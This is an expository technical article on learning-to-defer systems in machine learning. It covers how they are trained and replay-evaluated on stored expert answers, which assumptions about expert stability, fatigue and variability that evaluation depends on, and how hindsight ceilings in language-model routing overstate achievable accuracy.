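# Stored expert answers and live experts in systems that defer to humans: what offline evaluation can and cannot show

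## How deferral systems are trained and tested on stored expert answers

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for dividing decisions between a system and an expert. For each case, the system either answers or passes the case to the expert, and it learns from data which of the two is more likely to be right. The standard example is chest X-rays that may need a radiologist; another is social network posts that may need a human moderator. The expert can also be a second model, usually a larger and more expensive one.

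Builders of deferral systems need examples of the expert's answers for training. They mostly use *stored answers*, which someone gave when labelling the cases earlier, often for another purpose. In use, the system instead receives *live answers*, which the expert gives as each case arrives. Most published accuracy figures for deferral systems rest on stored answers, and how well those figures carry over to live use depends on how closely the stored and live answers agree.

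### The training table

A deferral system has two parts. The *classifier* $h$ takes the features $x$ of a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and returns one of a fixed list of answers. The *deferral rule* $r$, which many papers call the rejector, takes the same features and returns 0 if the classifier answers and 1 if the case goes to the expert, whose answer is $m$. Experts often know things that the features leave out, such as a patient's history, so the rule has to work without some of the information that makes the expert's answer useful.

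The training data is a table of triples, one row per case: the features $x$, the true label $y$ and the expert's stored answer $m$. In a pneumonia task, a row might hold an X-ray, the label "pneumonia" and a radiologist's answer "no pneumonia", which records an expert error. The label and the answer are separate columns even where people supplied both. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe a label that comes from a consensus of three or more radiologists and an answer that comes from one radiologist who took no part in the consensus. (Their paper swaps two of the letters, with $h$ for the human and $m$ for the classifier.)

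### The system loss and the best rule

The classifier and the expert count as one team, and the quantity to minimise is the team's error rate. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it as

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big].$$

$\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Since $r$ is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms counts for each case, which is the classifier's error if the system keeps the case and the expert's error if it defers.

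The best possible rule follows from taking the cases one at a time. If the classifier answers, it can do no better than name the most probable label, and it is then right with probability $\max_y P(y\mid x)$. If the expert answers, the chance of a right answer is $P(m=y\mid x)$. So the system should defer exactly when

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_y P(y\mid x).$$

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. A classifier that answers "cat" has a 70% chance of being right, so the system should defer to an expert who gets such photographs right 80% of the time, but not to one who gets them right 65% of the time, even though the classifier is unsure.

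Mozannar and Sontag allow a penalty for asking the expert, added to the expert's error. The system should then defer only when the expert beats the classifier by at least the size of the penalty. Mozannar and colleagues also consider a cap on the share of cases the system may defer, because an expert's time is limited.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of deferral predates the term. In work on character recognition that began in 1957, Chow studied classifiers that may decline to answer. In the version that became standard, each refusal carries a fixed penalty $c$, and the best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least $1-c$. The calculation does not include what happens to a case after the classifier refuses it.

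Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, included the next decision-maker in the training loss and named the method "learning to defer". They proved that learning with a reject option is the special case where the expert has the same loss on every example. They give the example of a melanoma detector that performs badly on non-pigmented tumours. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them than the detector and the patient would do better with the detector's answer.

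Madras and his co-authors treated the expert as a "fixed, unknown black-box". They found real decision data hard to obtain, so they trained a second classifier to stand in for the expert. In one experiment, on records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, they flipped the stand-in's predictions with 30% probability for people below the mean age. The stand-in was then less accurate overall than the model, but it was still reliable for the older group, and the deferring systems sent it more cases from that group. Even with this weaker expert, the best deferring systems showed *complementarity*, meaning that the classifier and expert together did better than either alone.

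### One extra output

The system loss is poorly suited to direct training because it counts errors. A tiny change in a network's weights usually doesn't change the count, so the gradient gives no direction for training. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate*, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

A network that chooses among $K$ answers ordinarily ends in $K$ scores. Mozannar and Sontag add one more, for deferral, so that a network for ten categories of photograph has eleven outputs. A softmax function turns the scores into shares $p$ that sum to 1. The surrogate loss on a row of the table is

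$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\perp}(x),$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the true label and $p_\perp$ the share of deferral. On a row where the expert was wrong, the second term vanishes, and training raises the true label's share at the expense of all the other outputs, deferral included. Where the expert was right, training pushes both shares up and they compete for the same total. At the minimum the shares come to

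$$p_k=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}.$$

For the blurred photograph and the 80% expert, this gives 0.39 to cat, 0.17 to dog and 0.44 to deferral. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers, as the best rule requires. Dividing all three by the same number doesn't change which is largest, which is why a single network can learn both parts at once. The network only needs the expert's column to show whether each answer was right.

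A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it always reproduces the best rule, and this was the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer. Raghu and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2019 that is also consistent. It trains a classifier, trains a second model to predict when the expert errs, and compares the two models' confidence. However, the classifier learns without regard to the expert, so it may use limited capacity on cases the expert would have handled. Mozannar and Sontag compared separate and joint training using 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten categories. System accuracy was 62.33% with separate training and 70.12% with joint training.

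Consistency guarantees assume a search over every possible function, so they can fail when the search is restricted to linear models. Mozannar and colleagues built cases in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together make no errors, but the earlier surrogates failed to find them. They also proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come close to such a pair. When the expert is right, their own surrogate adds the shares for the correct label and for deferral inside one logarithm, so the network can fit the label or defer without being penalised for not doing both. On 1,000 noisy synthetic points, where the lowest achievable error was 7.5%, their surrogate reached 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the 2020 surrogate and 11.2% for an exact but slow optimisation.

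Extending the design to several experts requires only more outputs. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, add one label per expert to the list of answers. Each added label has its own cost, which can combine the expert's errors with a fee for asking. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, in *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, send a case to the $k$ most cost-effective experts or models at once. Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, report that the extra-output design underfits when experts duplicate one another and suppresses rare specialists. They estimate the labels and the experts' reliability separately. For one expert, the 2020 formulation is still the common starting point. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), for example, set out the same loss, rule and surrogate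 in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* before they let the expert's accuracy change over time.

### Replay evaluation

Researchers test a trained system on rows of the table that they held back from training. The procedure, *replay evaluation*, runs as follows.

1. Give the features of each test case to the deferral rule, without the label or the expert's answer.
2. If the rule keeps the case, compare the classifier's answer with the true label.
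3. If the rule defers the case, look up the expert's stored answer and compare that with the true label.
4. Count the right answers and divide by the number of cases.

Nobody consults an expert at any point. The result is the system loss defined above, averaged over the rows of the test set instead of all possible cases. It is reported as accuracy, which is one minus the loss.

Take a test set of 1,000 cases. The rule keeps 800 and defers 200.

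| Cases | Number | Classifier right | Stored answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 800 | 760 (95%) | not used |
| Deferred | 200 | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |

The system gets 760 + 160 = 920 answers right, or 92%. The classifier alone would get 760 + 120 = 880 right, or 88%. *Coverage*, the share of cases that the classifier answers itself, is 80%. The four-point gain comes entirely from the deferred cases and equals the share deferred times the expert's advantage on them, 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.04. That is 40 cases, each of which depends on the expert's answer recorded in the file.

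Whether the pair is also better than the expert alone depends on the expert's stored answers to the 800 kept cases, which are not used in the system's own score. If the expert was right on fewer than 95% of them, the expert's total falls below 920 and the system shows complementarity. At 95% or above, sending every case to the expert would be at least as accurate, cost aside.

Researchers can also use replay to test different deferral cut-offs. The network gives each case a deferral score, so they can sort the test cases by score and move the cut-off. Each cut-off gives one coverage and one accuracy, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. The curve shows how much accuracy the system would lose if the expert had time for only half as many cases. Mozannar and colleagues draw such curves for every method they compare.

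Some studies don't look up expert answers at all. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* reports an overall score that assumes every deferred patient receives the correct diagnosis. Applied to the 1,000 cases, that assumption would credit the system with 760 right answers plus all 200 deferred cases, or 96%, and half of its eight-point lead over the classifier would come from assuming that the expert makes no mistakes.

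### Where the stored answers come from

The most familiar source of stored answers is a crowd. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes and trucks, and CIFAR-10H adds human answers to the 10,000 images in its test set. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker was told to be quick and accurate, sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels, and earned $1.50 for about 15 minutes. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image.

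Peterson and his co-authors wanted to train classifiers on the spread of human opinion about an image instead of a single correct label. They chose low-resolution pictures partly because people disagree about them more. Although they did not design the dataset for deferral research, it suits that purpose because it pairs human answers with known labels. Madras and colleagues had already suggested that a crowd could supply the expert answers. They reasoned that decision-makers share tendencies, so a model fitted to some of them might also work for others.

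Mozannar and Sontag used half of the 10,000 images to learn about the expert and the other half for testing. They simulated an average annotator as the expert by drawing one answer at random from the recorded counts for each image. This expert was right 95.22% of the time, with 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Their best system scored 96.29%, about one percentage point better than asking the expert about every image. Its classifier kept 51.67% of the images (the coverage) and was right on 99.2% of them. Those figures imply that the expert was right on roughly 93% of the deferred images, below the expert's overall average, so the deferred images were the harder ones. The separate-training method scored 95.09%, no better than the expert alone.

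The dataset is still used, sometimes with altered annotations and images. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) pools the annotations into three groups, treats each group as one expert, and adds errors so that each expert is strong on different categories. The system then receives photographs with added visual noise, although the annotators judged the clean versions.

Crowd labels are one entry in a wider stock. The benchmark that Mozannar and colleagues assembled contains five datasets with real human answers:

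| Dataset | Cases | Possible answers | Source of the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 10,000 | 10 | separate annotation |
| ImageNet-16H (photographs with added noise) | 1,200 | 16 | separate annotation |
| Hate speech (tweets) | 25,000 | 3 | one annotator at random |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 1,000 | 2 | separate annotation |
| NIH chest X-rays | 4,000 | 2 | one annotator at random |

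"Separate annotation" means that the people who supplied the expert's answers did not help produce the true labels. In the other two datasets, several people judged each case. Their consensus became the true label, and one of their answers, drawn at random, became the expert's answer. Annotators tend to agree with a consensus they helped form, so this can make the expert look somewhat more accurate than an outsider would.

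Clinical reads are scarcer. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, found only one suitable public dataset, Collab-CXR, in which up to ten radiologists read 324 chest X-rays with and without the help of an AI tool. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the reads into a single composite expert. They trained only the deferral rule and left the AI model unchanged, which suits hospitals that use proprietary models. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the findings and the unaided composite radiologist on 91.9%. Ordinary learning to defer also reached 92.0%. When the rule could also send a case to the radiologist together with the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred.

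Sun and colleagues present this as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human annotations. That claim seems to conflict with the 2023 benchmark's use of NIH chest X-rays, for which human readers also supplied the answers in the expert's column. Their claim that simulated experts are the current standard in the field is better supported. A simulated expert is a program that fills the expert's column when no person has, following a rule such as always being right on some categories and guessing on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments used a simulated expert on a set of tweets, and the later benchmark used a real annotator's answers for the same tweets.

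Researchers use stored expert answers because collecting new ones is expensive. Each example needs both a human answer and a reliable label, and Mozannar and Sontag judge that expert answers for an entire modern dataset may be prohibitively expensive. CIFAR-10H was comparatively cheap because its workers earned $1.50 each, less than radiologists would charge, for a total of about $3,900. Later studies can reuse their answers for free.

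Stored answers also let researchers repeat an experiment on different splits of the data. Mozannar and Sontag redrew the split of CIFAR-10H ten times to see how much the result depended on which images were in the test half. With live experts, each new split would require new sessions, and returning participants would already have seen the images.

Stored answers save the most expert work when researchers compare many methods. On each real dataset, Mozannar and colleagues compared their surrogate with six earlier methods over five random splits, using a fifth of the data for testing. For CIFAR-10H, each split had 2,000 test images, so comparing all seven methods with live experts could require as many as 70,000 new answers. Using stored answers required no new ones. It also meant that no method could rank higher just because an expert happened to perform better when tested with it, since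 all seven used the same answers.

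## What it means to treat an expert as fixed

Replay evaluation gives the right accuracy only if experts would do as well on the deferred cases today as they did when they recorded their answers. Papers usually state this condition only by calling the expert "fixed" or "static". Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise existing methods for treating people as "static oracles". Calling an expert fixed combines five separate assumptions, and an expert can meet some but not others. For example, a doctor may be equally accurate at all hours but look more carefully at a scan after hearing that a machine was unsure about it.

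### The five assumptions

An expert's answer $m$ can depend on more than the features $x$ of the case. Its distribution can be written as

$$P(m\mid x;\,t,s,o,c),$$

where $t$ is the time at which the expert answers, $s$ is what the expert knows about the deferral, $o$ is the set of other cases the expert receives, and $c$ is the conditions, meaning the information the expert can see and what depends on the answer. For a completely fixed expert, an answer is always available and its distribution is $P(m\mid x)$, whatever the other four values are. That amounts to five assumptions.

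1. *Availability*: there is an answer for every case. In training, the expert's column has no gaps. In live use, the expert responds whenever the system defers.
2. *Stability*: the distribution for a given case does not change with $t$. Mou and colleagues drop this assumption by giving the expert a separate distribution, $P_t(m_t\mid x)$, at each step of a working session.
3. *Indifference to deferral*: the distribution does not change with $s$. It makes no difference whether the system deferred the case, why it did so, or what message came with it.
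4. *Independence*: the distribution does not change with $o$. The expert would answer this case in the same way after ten easy cases or a hundred hard ones.
5. *Same conditions*: $c$ was the same when the expert recorded the answer as it is in live use.

According to *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the standard set-up for several experts assumes that the same experts are available throughout deployment and that the training data contain every expert's answer to every input. The first of these availability assumptions fails when the experts are clinicians who work in shifts.

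The assumption that experts are indifferent to deferral is easy to overlook because even newly collected answers can miss deferral's effect. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study that hired online workers to label cases for a deferral system. The workers didn't know which cases the system had deferred, so their answers were no closer to live answers than old labels would have been. Bondi and her co-authors found that telling people about deferral changed their accuracy.

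*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) models deferral as a treatment, like a drug. Each case has two *potential outcomes*: the result if the classifier answers and the result if the expert answers. The paper assumes that neither outcome depends on which other cases the system defers, a formal version of independence that statisticians call "no interference". Its notation also has only one outcome for "the expert answered", so it cannot represent an expert who reacts differently to different messages.

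Stability and independence are easy to confuse because a tired expert can violate either. In the model that Mou and colleagues use, the expert's accuracy depends on their position in the session, regardless of what the system does. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it depends on a workload counter that goes up by one each time the system sends the expert a case and does not change when the classifier answers. The deferral rule therefore causes some of the fatigue. Sending an easy case now can make the expert less reliable on a hard one later, so the best rule can no longer treat each case separately.

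The same-conditions assumption is that experts gave the stored answers under the conditions a live expert would face. CIFAR-10H workers harmed nobody when they mistook a cat for a dog, but a live expert's mistake may cause harm. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* breaks the assumption outright because it uses noisy photographs with stored answers that people gave for clean ones. Palomba and colleagues allow in principle for an expert who sees more than the model does, but they assume that both see the same information to keep the notation simple.

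Extra information can change an expert's accuracy even if the distribution of answers stays the same. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 30% of X-rays of a certain type, with or without the patient's history. With the history, more of those diagnoses may be correct. Treating the expert's accuracy as fixed therefore means assuming that the expert's chance of being right, $P(m=y\mid x)$, stays the same.

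Whether an expert counts as fixed also depends on what $x$ includes. If a radiologist's accuracy varies only with the hour, adding the hour to the features makes the radiologist fixed again. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does this in its theory by allowing the features to include the round number. Adding the hour helps in practice only if the stored answers are labeled with the hour and cover the hours when the system will run.

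### A fixed distribution is weaker than a fixed answer

Some papers define the expert as a function that returns one answer for each input, so the expert would give the same answer to the same X-ray every time. Real radiologists may not, particularly when a faint shadow could be either of two things. If a radiologist reads that X-ray correctly 80% of the time, the distribution of answers is fixed, but individual answers vary. The stored answer may therefore be wrong and the live one right, or the reverse.

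Standard theory requires only that the distribution of the expert's answers be fixed. The best rule for deferring depends on the expert only through the expert's chance of being right on a given case. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), for instance, the quantity to minimise is an average over random cases, labels and expert answers, so an expert need not give the same answer when shown the same case again.

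If the distribution of an expert's answers is fixed, replay accuracy matches live accuracy on average over many cases, though any particular test will differ somewhat by chance. A replay result can support a claim about an individual, such as that the system would have caught this patient's pneumonia, only if the expert's answer to that case is fixed.

### The argument from replay to live accuracy

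The argument for trusting replay moves from stored answers to a live expert by changing one thing at a time, and each change requires a premise.

| Premise | Assumption about the expert | A failure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The live system meets the same mix of cases and defers the same ones. | None | A hospital starts to admit a new group of patients. |
| Every deferred case has a stored answer and will get a live one. | Availability | Nobody reviewed the case, or nobody is on duty. |
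| The expert is as likely to be right now as before. | Stability | The expert is tired, or has improved with practice. |
| Deferral does not alter that likelihood. | Indifference to deferral | A message that the machine was unsure makes the expert look harder. |
| The rest of the expert's queue does not alter it. | Independence | The system has already sent a hundred cases that day. |
| The information and the stakes do not alter it. | Same conditions | The live expert can read the patient's history. |

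If all six premises hold, the expert's expected accuracy on the deferred cases is the same live as in the stored answers. The classifier's answers on the kept cases are also the same, so the live and offline totals agree on average.

The argument is valid, but its premises are stronger than the conclusion requires. Fatigue could lower an expert's accuracy by five points while a warning about difficult cases raises it by five. Replay would then give the right total even though two premises were false. A live test that matches replay therefore doesn't show that the expert is fixed.

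### The size of the gap

Let $D$ be the share of cases the system defers, $a_{\text{kept}}$ the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and $a_{\text{stored}}$ and $a_{\text{live}}$ the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases in the file and in live use. Then

$$A_{\text{replay}}=(1-D)\,a_{\text{kept}}+D\,a_{\text{stored}},\qquad A_{\text{live}}=(1-D)\,a_{\text{kept}}+D\,a_{\text{live}}.$$

The kept cases contribute the same amount to both, so subtracting leaves

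$$A_{\text{live}}-A_{\text{replay}}=D\,(a_{\text{live}}-a_{\text{stored}}).$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system deferred 200 and the stored answers were right on 80% of them, for a replay accuracy of 92%. If the live expert is right on only 70% of the deferred cases, the system's accuracy drops by 0.20 × 0.10, or two percentage points, to 90%. At 60%, the loss is four points and accuracy is 88%, the same as the classifier achieves alone, so deferral adds no accuracy. A live expert can also do better than the stored answers, and one who was right on 90% would raise the system's accuracy to 94%.

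A system that defers very few cases will show a small gap however badly the expert does. Bondi and colleagues chose a filter for wildlife photographs that defers 1% of images, so a ten-point fall in human accuracy would lower the system's overall accuracy by only a tenth of a point. But the benefit of deferral shrinks in the same proportion as the gap, so a small gap isn't very reassuring. In the 1,000-case example, a ten-point fall halves the expert's 20-point advantage over the classifier, which removes half the benefit of deferral whatever the value of $D$.

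The formula holds only if the rule defers the same cases in both settings. Some newer rules, including one that Mou and colleagues propose, use the expert's recent record to choose which cases to defer. If the live expert makes a mistake that isn't in the file, such a rule may defer different cases from then on. When that happens, the kept cases no longer cancel, and the gap includes the effect of the changed decisions.

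### A frozen model, a fraud analyst and a tired radiologist

The assumptions hold best when the expert is another model. A large model with frozen weights that handles each case in a fresh session and always returns its most probable answer will give the same output next month as today, so its answer is fixed in the strict sense. Its developers can also run it on every case, cost aside. If they sample its answers at random instead, only the distribution of answers is fixed, which is still enough for the theory. Mou and colleagues remark that much of the existing work could apply equally well to a black-box model behind an interface.

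Even here, the assumptions depend on how people run the model. If a provider updates it under the same name, the stability assumption no longer holds. If a developer adds the classifier's guess to the prompt, deferral can affect the model's answers, and if the session retains earlier cases, its answers are no longer independent across cases.

A fraud analyst is much further from the ideal. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe online shops where models process thousands of purchases a day and analysts review only the hardest, perhaps 5%. At that rate, a file of 10,000 purchases would hold 500 expert answers and 9,500 blanks.

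The difficulty of those 500 purchases doesn't in itself make the analyst less fixed. Analysts will be less accurate on them than on ordinary purchases, but replay accounts for this by using the analysts' answers to those very cases. Replay works for a new rule that defers only some of the 500, but if the rule defers any of the other 9,500, there is no stored answer to look up. For this reason, Leitão and colleagues argue that learning to defer cannot be used to upgrade a deferral system that is already running.

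The 500 answers have other weaknesses. Analysts see the model's score while they decide, so their answers include their reaction to that model, and a new model would show them different scores. Some true labels are also missing, because a shop can't find out whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent. Leitão and colleagues add that decision-makers learn and revise their beliefs, which would make their decisions less stable over a longer period.

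Even if every case has a stored answer, the answer to a case that a radiologist sees late in a shift may come from a fresher reader. Mou and colleagues use the example of someone who tires over a shift of more than ten hours and perhaps recovers for a while after lunch. If the tiredness comes from the hours worked, stability fails. If it comes from the number of scans, independence fails as well, and the radiologist would be more accurate under a deferral rule that sends fewer scans. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, about three times the usual load.

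A change in the radiologist's accuracy can make the replay score wrong without making the deferral rule wrong. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of one type of scan, and the radiologist's accuracy on these scans falls from 90% in the morning to 80% in the evening. The system should defer them at both times, although a replay based on morning answers would overstate the evening accuracy by ten points. If the radiologist's accuracy instead falls to 65%, the system should leave the evening scans to the classifier, but a rule that ignores the time will still defer them. Mou and colleagues call this change in which of the two is more accurate a "temporal crossing", and show that a rule gains nothing from tracking the expert unless one occurs.

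Replay can even give the right average for a radiologist who tires, if the stored answers come from all parts of the shift in the same proportions as the live cases. The score would then be correct for a rule that ignores the time of day, but it wouldn't show that a better rule was possible.

### In defence of the fixed expert

Treating the expert as fixed is a reasonable simplification for comparing algorithms, because every method is given the same answers. Suppose the live expert is ten points less accurate than the stored answers on every kind of case, and two methods each defer 20% of cases. By the gap formula, both methods lose two points of accuracy. The published accuracies would then be two points too high, but the ranking would still be correct, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to know which method to develop further.

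Some evidence also suggests that realistic changes in an expert can leave a system's decisions unchanged. Mou and colleagues based one simulation on how radiology residents' reports varied over the working week, and scaled that variation to the range of accuracy measured for individual radiologists. The variation was too small to change the deferral decision. To tell the methods apart, they doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the swings within each day by three or six. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

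The defence is weaker when methods defer different shares of cases. Suppose method A, the system in the 1,000-case example, defers 20% and scores 92% on replay, while method B defers 5% and scores 91%. If the live expert is ten points less accurate than the stored answers, A falls to 90% and B to 90.5%, so B is now ahead. The order reverses once the drop in the expert's accuracy exceeds A's lead divided by the difference in the shares deferred, which here is 1 point divided by 0.15, or about 6.7 points. Comparing methods at equal coverage removes this problem, but the order can still change if the expert gets worse mainly on the cases that one method defers. Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may affect hard cases differently from easy ones.

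Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on a set of photographs, with simulated experts who stayed accurate, tired normally or tired rapidly. They scored each method by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve, which is its average accuracy over all levels of coverage. When they trained and tested the methods on the same pattern of fatigue, the ranking was the same for all three patterns, which supports the defence.

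The order changed when Zhang and colleagues trained the methods on a broad mix of experts and then tested them on a single pattern without retraining. With the steady expert, training the classifier and the deferral rule together scored 77.25, and training them separately scored 75.22. With the rapidly tiring expert, joint training scored 63.85 and separate training scored 67.49. Zhang and colleagues' method, which tracks the expert's workload, came first in every test. A team that trains on stored answers and then deploys the system with a live expert is closer to this second experiment, because it has no live answers to retrain on at the start.

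A smaller test by Mou and colleagues shows that which system does better can depend on whether the expert improves or gets worse. They trained an ordinary deferral system and one that reads the expert's recent record on sessions of 50 images, using simulated experts modelled on three CIFAR-10H workers. They then added ten more images and raised or lowered the expert's accuracy. For one worker, the record-reading system was 1.58 points behind the ordinary one when the expert became ten points less accurate, and 0.96 points ahead when the expert became ten points more accurate. For another, it was about half a point ahead after the fall and half a point behind after the rise. For the third, it stayed well ahead throughout. The reversals probably occurred because the two systems deferred at different rates, and a change in the expert's accuracy has a larger effect on the system that relies more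 on the expert.

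## One recorded answer where the expert might have given several

A stored answer is one draw from the answers the expert might have given. If a radiologist reads a faint shadow correctly 80% of the time, the file holds a single answer, which doesn't show how often the radiologist would be right.

### Variation within an expert, between experts and in a majority

If 80% of the answers to one X-ray are "pneumonia", a single radiologist may be giving that answer 80% of the time, or eight out of ten radiologists may always give it while the other two always say no. A system that sends the X-ray to a randomly chosen radiologist gets "pneumonia" 80% of the time in either case. Asking the same radiologist again may change the answer in the first case, but in the second the system could get a different answer only by asking someone else.

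Real disagreement reflects both inconsistency within each person and lasting differences between people. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people gave numerical judgments about ambiguous pictures, and some repeated the task five months later. The rank correlation was about 0.67 between different people and 0.788 between one person's two attempts. People were not fully consistent, but they agreed with themselves more than with others, which points to lasting personal differences. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also traced much of the disagreement to stable habits of individual annotators.

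A majority vote can produce an answer that no single expert would reliably give. If three radiologists are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A file of majority answers would therefore overstate the accuracy of a single radiologist on duty by 8.4 percentage points. If a system defers 20% of its cases, this would inflate its replay accuracy by about 1.7 points.

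Majority votes are also more repeatable than individual experts' answers. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* compared two panels of three radiologists on about 1,100 chest X-rays. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, agreement was 0.44 between individual readers and 0.62 between the panels' majority votes, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

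### How often experts change their answers

In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored 15 tumour samples twice, on different days. They judged whether the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1 reached a cutoff, which gave 4,441 pairs of readings. Between the two days, 4.1% of the answers changed at the 1% cutoff and 8.6% at the 50% cutoff. The pathologists were taking a training course, so some of the changes may reflect learning.

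Four radiologists in *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists* changed their minds more often. Each read 65 lung CT scans twice and classified each as normal or abnormal. They contradicted themselves on 11, 14, 15 and 21 scans, or 17% to 32% of the total.

The overall rate of changed answers does not show how uncertainty is spread over cases. If an expert gives one of two answers with probability $p$, two independent readings differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The 8.6% rate would arise if pathologists gave their less usual answer 4.5% of the time on every sample, or if they gave each answer half the time on 17% of samples and always gave the same answer on the rest. The second pattern matters more for deferral, because systems tend to defer the harder cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier finding that suggests real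 uncertainty is uneven. Pathologists who saw their own breast biopsy cases again after six months agreed with their first diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, but in only 53% of benign cases with atypical cells.

### Why one draw can be enough for training

The best deferral rule depends on how often the expert is right on cases of a given kind, and single draws from many such cases estimate that rate. In Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, the expert's answer appears only in the term for deferral. Averaging that term over the answers the expert might give yields

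$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_\perp(x)\mid x\big]=P(m=y\mid x)\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The right side uses the expert's true reliability, but each row of the table records only one answer, which is either right or wrong. If a radiologist who is right 80% of the time reads 100 similar X-rays, the table will hold about 80 right answers, give or take four. When labelled cases are plentiful, it is usually better to spread a fixed number of expert answers over many cases than to collect several answers for each of a few.

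Chance in which expert answer was recorded also has a modest effect on replay evaluation. In the earlier test of 1,000 cases, the system deferred 200 and the expert was right on 80% of them. A fresh set of expert answers to the same cases would typically change the system's accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points.

Single recorded answers mislead when researchers use them to label either the expert or the classifier as the winner of each row. Suppose that on one type of case the expert is right 80% of the time and the classifier 60%, independently. If the classifier is labeled the winner whenever it is right, because it is cheaper, it wins 60% of the rows. The expert wins only the 32% where the expert is right and the classifier is wrong. A rule trained to predict the winner will leave every case of this type to the classifier, although deferring them to the expert would be more accurate,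 and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

The same problem arises in language model routing, where the deferral rule, called a router, chooses among several models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed one router's training labels to credit every model that tied for best, because crediting only one had biased the labels. In the example, crediting both parties when both are right would restore the expert's lead.

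Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how unstable such winners are. They took 200 training questions from each of three datasets, reworded every question five ways, and ran six models five times on each wording. The winning model changed at least once for 97% of questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for 64.5% in the mathematics set MATH-500. A change of winner matters little when two models are almost equally good, so these figures overstate the practical harm. But they also trained 100 routers, each on a different single draw per question and model, and the routers' test performance varied even though everything else was the same. With so few questions, the noise probably didn't average out much.

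### The inflated hindsight ceiling

Papers often report a ceiling for deferral, which is the accuracy of a "perfect" rule that picks whichever of the classifier and the expert turned out to be right. This ceiling can be far above what any usable rule could achieve.

Let the classifier and the expert each be right 90% of the time on every case, with independent errors that nothing in the features predicts. Out of 100 cases, the expected results are:

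| Classifier | Expert | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 |

With hindsight, the perfect rule fails only on the last case and scores 99%. A real rule must choose before it knows who is right. If it defers a share $D$ of the cases, its expected accuracy is

$$(1-D)\times 0.9+D\times 0.9=0.9,$$

whichever cases it picks. The extra nine points come from seeing the results first. A frozen classifier would always return the same answer to a given case, but the argument still applies if the features don't reveal which of its answers are wrong.

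The same table could also fit a situation where deferral works very well. The classifier might always fail on one recognisable type of case and the expert always on another, with a 1% overlap. A rule that recognised the two types would then reach 99%. The ceiling alone cannot distinguish these situations. Repeated answers would show whether the expert fails on the same cases each time, but whether a rule can predict the classifier's failures depends on the features.

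Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works out the general case for language models whose answers vary from run to run. If model $j$ answers a question correctly with probability $p_j$, a router that commits to one model can do no better than $\max_j p_j$. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1-\prod_j(1-p_j).$$

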